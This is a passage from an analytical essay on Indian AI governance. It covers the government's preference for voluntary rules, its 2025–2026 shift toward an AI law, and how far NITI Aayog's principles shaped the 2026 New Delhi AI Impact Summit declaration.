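Industrial policy explains India's preference for voluntary rules more than NITI Aayog does. In the April 2023 reply, MeitY called AI a strategic area that would have a "kinetic effect" on entrepreneurship and business, according to The Morung Express' *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country*. Under its terms of reference, the drafting committee later had to write guidelines that would promote "ease of doing business" and the global competitiveness of Indian firms. A committee with those instructions was unlikely to propose strict licensing, whatever NITI Aayog had written. The committee also had investors in mind, and argued that India had to be "perceived as a hub for AI" before private entrepreneurs would drive innovation.

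The government was less consistent than this suggests. Two months after the 2023 reply, MeitY indicated that it would regulate AI through a planned Digital India Act, according to Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023). In late 2025, the committee was still recommending amendments to the old Information Technology Act.

On 1 March 2024, MeitY issued a much stricter advisory, which told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering under-tested or unreliable AI models to Indian users. Start-up founders and investors protested. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior IT minister, said that the advisory was not aimed at start-ups, and on 15 March MeitY replaced it with a version that asked for labels and dropped the permission requirement. This episode can't be the origin of the government's preference for voluntary rules, because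 the government had already ruled out a law a year earlier, but it may have reinforced that preference. The 2025 committee's advice against mandatory approvals seems to draw on the episode, although the committee doesn't discuss the advisory.

The government's own account also suggests that this preference did not come from NITI Aayog. Construction World's *India Unveils Risk-Based AI Governance Framework* reports that "global legal frameworks and extensive stakeholder consultations" shaped the government's techno-legal approach.

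The government was also willing to make binding rules. MeitY published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content on 22 October 2025, two weeks before it released the Guidelines, and the final rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Services that let people create or share realistic synthetic audio, images and video must label that content. Large social networks must also ask users to declare such content and check the declarations. Platforms have three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or the government orders it, down from 36. Older rules from CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, require companies to report cyber incidents within six hours, including those that involve AI systems.

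MeitY could make the labelling rules under the Information Technology Act, without going to Parliament. The rules also suit the techno-legal approach, because software can check a file for a label but cannot determine whether a hiring criterion is fair.

### The turn towards a law

In December 2025 the government told Parliament that India did not need a cross-sector AI law at that stage. By April 2026 its position was shifting. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the new AIGEG would advocate a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models.

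In July, IT secretary S. Krishnan, who had signed the foreword to the Guidelines, said that India needed "a well-calibrated set of rules" with safeguards that AI platforms must follow (Prokerala, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). He said that the United States, once the loudest opponent of AI regulation, was now regulating access to some frontier models, and that India had exchanged views with the European Union and with Pax Silica, a US-led technology partnership. He did not mention NITI Aayog in the reported remarks.

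These remarks fit the industrial explanation well. While the United States opposed regulation, a strict Indian law might have driven investment elsewhere. That risk fell once the United States began to regulate.

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. According to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), he called safety "the most important point" and singled out deepfakes. He still wanted industry to take the main responsibility for addressing the risks, and he wanted a "techno-legal solution" rather than legislation alone. The paper would be the foundation of that framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026).

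Vaishnaw went further on 23 October, telling a conference in New Delhi that AI's risks now warrant a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). A Malayalam-language report, Mathrubhumi's *India to Start Consultations on Artificial Intelligence Regulation Soon* (2026), also described the coming consultations as about legislation.

A law would be equally compatible with Part 2 and the 2025 Guidelines. The Guidelines' long-term plan includes new laws for emerging risks. But Krishnan and Vaishnaw gave frontier models, deepfakes and cyberattacks as their reasons, while NITI Aayog had based its argument for stricter rules on people's fundamental rights and on cases such as a system wrongly turning away a patient or a welfare claimant.

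On 6 December Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had delayed the consultation paper, citing developments in advanced AI models.

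## Did NITI Aayog's ideas shape India's positions at the 2026 AI Impact Summit?

NITI Aayog's ideas only partly shaped India's positions at the summit. India's slogan, "AI for All", and its plan to develop AI that other developing countries could use both go back to NITI Aayog's 2018 strategy. The NITI principles of 2021 had little visible effect. The summit's declaration does not mention privacy, discrimination, transparency or accountability.

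New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. It was the fourth international AI summit in a series, after Bletchley Park, Seoul and Paris, and the first in the Global South. According to Rai (2026) in *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, MeitY organised it with the IndiaAI Mission, and about 300,000 people attended.

### What India argued for

India's main complaint was that a few companies and countries control most of the computing power, data and models. IT secretary Krishnan made this complaint in his foreword to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. The government's answer was to "democratise" these resources, which at home meant subsidising them. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government explainer published on 8 February, advertises access to more than 38,000 graphics processors for under 100 rupees an hour, less than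 half the usual price worldwide.

India also promoted digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as Aadhaar, its digital identity scheme, and UPI, its instant payment network. Ravindran's committee argued that deploying AI at scale can be too expensive for developing countries, and that these systems lower the cost because an AI service can reuse them to identify people, exchange data and take payments. Krishnan called India's platforms "a globally replicable model".

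The committee thought India's approach to governance, too, "could benefit countries in the Global South". It asked the government to make AI governance part of foreign policy and to deliver "tangible outcomes" as host of the summit. The Press Information Bureau's explainer of 15 February, also titled *India AI Governance Guidelines*, presented the Guidelines as a summit release, although MeitY had published them three months earlier. The bureau wrote that the Guidelines strengthened India's ambition to lead in responsible AI governance worldwide. It credited NITI Aayog as the "anchor institution" for the national AI strategy.

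The argument about access has a clear precedent in that strategy. In 2018 NITI Aayog wanted approaches that "democratize access to and further development of AI". It suggested shared computing infrastructure and a "CERN for AI", an international research agency modelled on the European physics laboratory. But it thought India was "some distance away" from consistently producing pioneering AI, and recommended adapting other countries' technology. By 2026 the government wanted to build "the full AI stack" itself.

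### From "AI for All" to the summit

NITI Aayog introduced #AIforAll in 2018 as "the brand proposed for India". It meant using AI for social and inclusive growth, even where private companies might not invest enough. The slogan also appears on the cover of Part 1 of NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI* (2021). That paper is about preventing harm, and in its foreword Rajiv Kumar, then the agency's vice-chairman, put "AI for All" at its core, so the slogan now covered protection as well as access. NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), a paper on facial recognition, claims that the 2018 strategy "coined" the phrase.

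The government has since been inconsistent about who originated "AI for All". The preface to the 2025 Guidelines attributes the vision to the prime minister. The explainer of 15 February uses the slogan without naming an originator. On 23 February, the Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Rural India* (2026) described #AIforAll as the framework of NITI Aayog's strategy. In March, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) wrote that India had advanced the cause of "AI for All" at the summit.

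"AI for All" is an ordinary phrase, and an American non-profit called AI4ALL has existed since 2017, so the wording alone would be weak evidence of NITI Aayog's influence. But the government's own publications connect the slogan to NITI Aayog, and Rai describes it as the theme of the summit. This documented influence is on branding, and by 2026 the slogan mostly meant access again.

NITI Aayog's other big idea in 2018 was that India could be a "Garage" for emerging and developing economies. India would solve its own problems with AI, at a scale that made it a good test bed, and then help similar countries copy the solutions. IndBiz's *India's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, an undated government page for investors, repeats the idea.

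The summit's nearest equivalent to NITI Aayog's "AI garage" was the Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary platform for copying and scaling up successful uses of AI across regions. The idea is similar, but the platform doesn't use the word "garage" and is open to successful uses from anywhere, not only from India. The idea also may not have come from NITI Aayog. India had already offered its identity and payment systems to other countries during its G20 presidency in 2023, and extending that offer to AI would produce a similar platform.

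### The themes and working areas

India organised the summit around three themes. "People" covered AI that protects rights, builds trust and widens access to services, "Planet" covered energy efficiency and climate, and "Progress" covered innovation and economic growth. Officials called these themes "sutras", but they are different from the seven sutras in the 2025 Guidelines.

Below the themes were seven working areas, called "chakras" after the Sanskrit word for wheel. According to the Press Information Bureau, more than 100 countries took part in the groups that worked on them. Each area produced something that the final declaration mentions:

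| Working area before the summit | Aim | Result in the declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Human Capital | Skills and changing jobs | Principles for reskilling and a workforce playbook |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that diverse communities can use | A platform for sharing good practice |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Transparency, accountability and shared safeguards | Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools and benchmarks |
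| Science | Wider participation in AI-based research | A network of scientific institutions |
| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI that uses fewer resources | Guiding principles and an infrastructure playbook |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Fair access to computing, data and models | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| AI for Economic Development & Social Good | Spreading useful applications | Global AI Impact Commons |

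Three of the names changed in the final text. "Safe and Trusted AI" became "Secure and Trusted AI", "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment", and "Economic Development" became "Economic Growth". The final text also dropped the aims of transparency and accountability.

Diplomacy may explain the changes. The United States and Britain refused to sign the February 2025 Paris summit statement, whose title called for "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi text, which contains neither adjective.

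### The declaration and the NITI principles

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) is short, and most of it concerns access, skills, science and growth. Set beside the NITI principles, it looks like this:

| NITI principle | Nearest wording in the New Delhi Declaration |
|---|---|
| Safety and reliability | "Secure, trustworthy and robust AI" |
| Equality | None |
| Inclusivity and non-discrimination | AI can "uplift all sections of society" |
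| Privacy and security | Security of AI systems, but nothing on privacy |
| Transparency | None |
| Accountability | None |
| Positive human values | "Welfare for all, Happiness of all" |

The declaration matches NITI Aayog's principles only loosely. Its "robust" is close to NITI Aayog's "reliable", but NITI Aayog also called for compensation for harm, which has no equivalent in the declaration. On inclusion, NITI Aayog was concerned with people being wrongly excluded, while the declaration is about what people can gain by using AI. The declaration's "welfare for all", a translation of a Sanskrit motto, is about as vague as NITI Aayog's "positive human values".

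The passage on secure AI is much closer to the 2025 Guidelines. The endorsers recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policies that enable innovation. Ravindran's committee had recommended the same combination for India. The United States also prefers it, so India may not have had to push for it.

The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text. The endorsers describe the charter on access, the Trusted AI Commons, and the summit's guidelines and principles in general as "voluntary and non-binding". They mostly "take note of" the results, a diplomatic phrase for acknowledging a document without promising to follow it.

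These mild terms attracted many countries. On 21 February Vaishnaw announced 88 endorsers, comprising 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

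The United States and China endorsed the declaration, as did Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Nigeria and South Africa were not among the first 91 endorsers, which was awkward for a summit meant to give developing countries a voice.

### What NITI Aayog was doing by then

MeitY ran the summit, and NITI Aayog's visible part in it was small. The explainer of 8 February cites NITI Aayog's October 2025 report *AI for Inclusive Societal Development*, on how AI could widen access to services for India's 490 million informal workers. It also mentions NITI Aayog's proposed Mission Digital ShramSetu, which would make AI affordable for those workers. The Press Information Bureau lists the mission among India's efforts to make AI safe and accountable, although its purpose is access.

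At the summit, Anna Roy, who signed the acknowledgements in both the 2018 strategy and Part 1, promoted start-ups founded by women. According to IANS's *Summit should establish India as leading AI player globally* (2026), she announced ten winners from more than 800 applications and a training programme for 150 shortlisted companies. She hoped the summit would establish India as a leading AI player. The IANS report includes no comments from her on responsible AI.

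NITI Aayog's publications changed in the same way. The 2024 facial recognition paper, which seems to be the latest in the Responsible AI series, has annexes on threats to people's rights and on the *Puttaswamy* case, in which the Supreme Court recognised a right to privacy.

A year later, NITI Aayog's *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025) focused on how India could raise its annual economic growth from 5.7% to 8%, which would make the economy worth $8.3 trillion in 2035 instead of $6.6 trillion. (*Viksit Bharat*, "developed India", is the government's goal for 2047.) NITI Aayog estimated that adopting AI across industries could close 30–35% of the gap, and using AI in research and development at least another 20–30%. The consulting firm McKinsey provided analysis and had two people on the expert council. Rahul Matthan, who helped write the seven sutras, was also a member.

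In the growth report, governance is one of several conditions for adoption. NITI Aayog suggested teaching company boards about AI risks, testing explainable credit models in sandboxes and letting borrowers opt out of data sharing. But it also wanted India to become "the data capital of the world", and suggested requiring 20–25% of new vehicles each year to supply anonymised data. In 2021 it had treated data mainly as something developers must protect.

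According to NITI Aayog's *Frontier Tech Hub* page, the tasks of the team behind this work still include helping departments reduce risks, but its main objectives are to find opportunities, scale up deployment, measure the effect on growth and spread its work globally. The newest entries in NITI Aayog's *Division Reports*, from August to November 2026, concern industrial subsidies, public investment, trade, electric vehicles and skills, and none has AI in its title.

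NITI Aayog has largely turned from responsible AI to growth and adoption. Its work on informal workers is partly an exception because it continues the concern for inclusion, but it focuses on bringing AI to people who lack it. The growth report differs more from the 2018 strategy than their shared slogan suggests, because in 2018 NITI Aayog wanted "optimisation of social goods, rather than maximisation of topline growth".

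### Access first, or binding rules?

Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, judged the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that delegates had talked in the corridors about child safety, national security and loss of control, but none of this reached the official outcome.

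AI companies voluntarily agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that AI developers have neglected. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thought it "a good sign" that there were any commitments, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

India argued that most of the world has yet to benefit from AI. Vaishnaw said the prime minister's vision was to "democratise [AI] technology, deploy it at scale, and make it accessible to all", according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). He also called for collective solutions to AI's risks.

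This is a serious argument, because a rule that delayed services such as Kisan e-Mitra would leave people waiting for help. Kisan e-Mitra, the government's voice chatbot for farmers, answers more than 20,000 questions a day in 11 languages. The argument also links access to safety, since a chatbot that misunderstands a farmer's language may give her wrong information about a payment. Testing in more languages therefore both includes and protects her. The commitment on testing is the summit result closest to NITI Aayog's principle of non-discrimination.

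But she would still need somewhere to complain when the chatbot was wrong, and neither the declaration nor the two company commitments provide one. NITI Aayog had wanted campaigns that told people their rights, but the summit's campaign asked the public to pledge to use AI responsibly. New India Samachar reported that 250,946 people did so within 24 hours, setting a Guinness World Record for India.

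The lack of binding commitments also weakened India's cause. Nolan reported that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, and thought the declaration avoided the problem. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, rejected centralised global oversight at the summit and urged countries to build on American technology. India joined the US-led Pax Silica the same week.

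India could reasonably reply that the United States would not have endorsed a stronger declaration. India did well commercially from the summit, since Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Other developing countries got less. Kenya endorsed the declaration, but its researchers gained no right to cheap processors, because the charter on access is voluntary, like everything else agreed at the summit.
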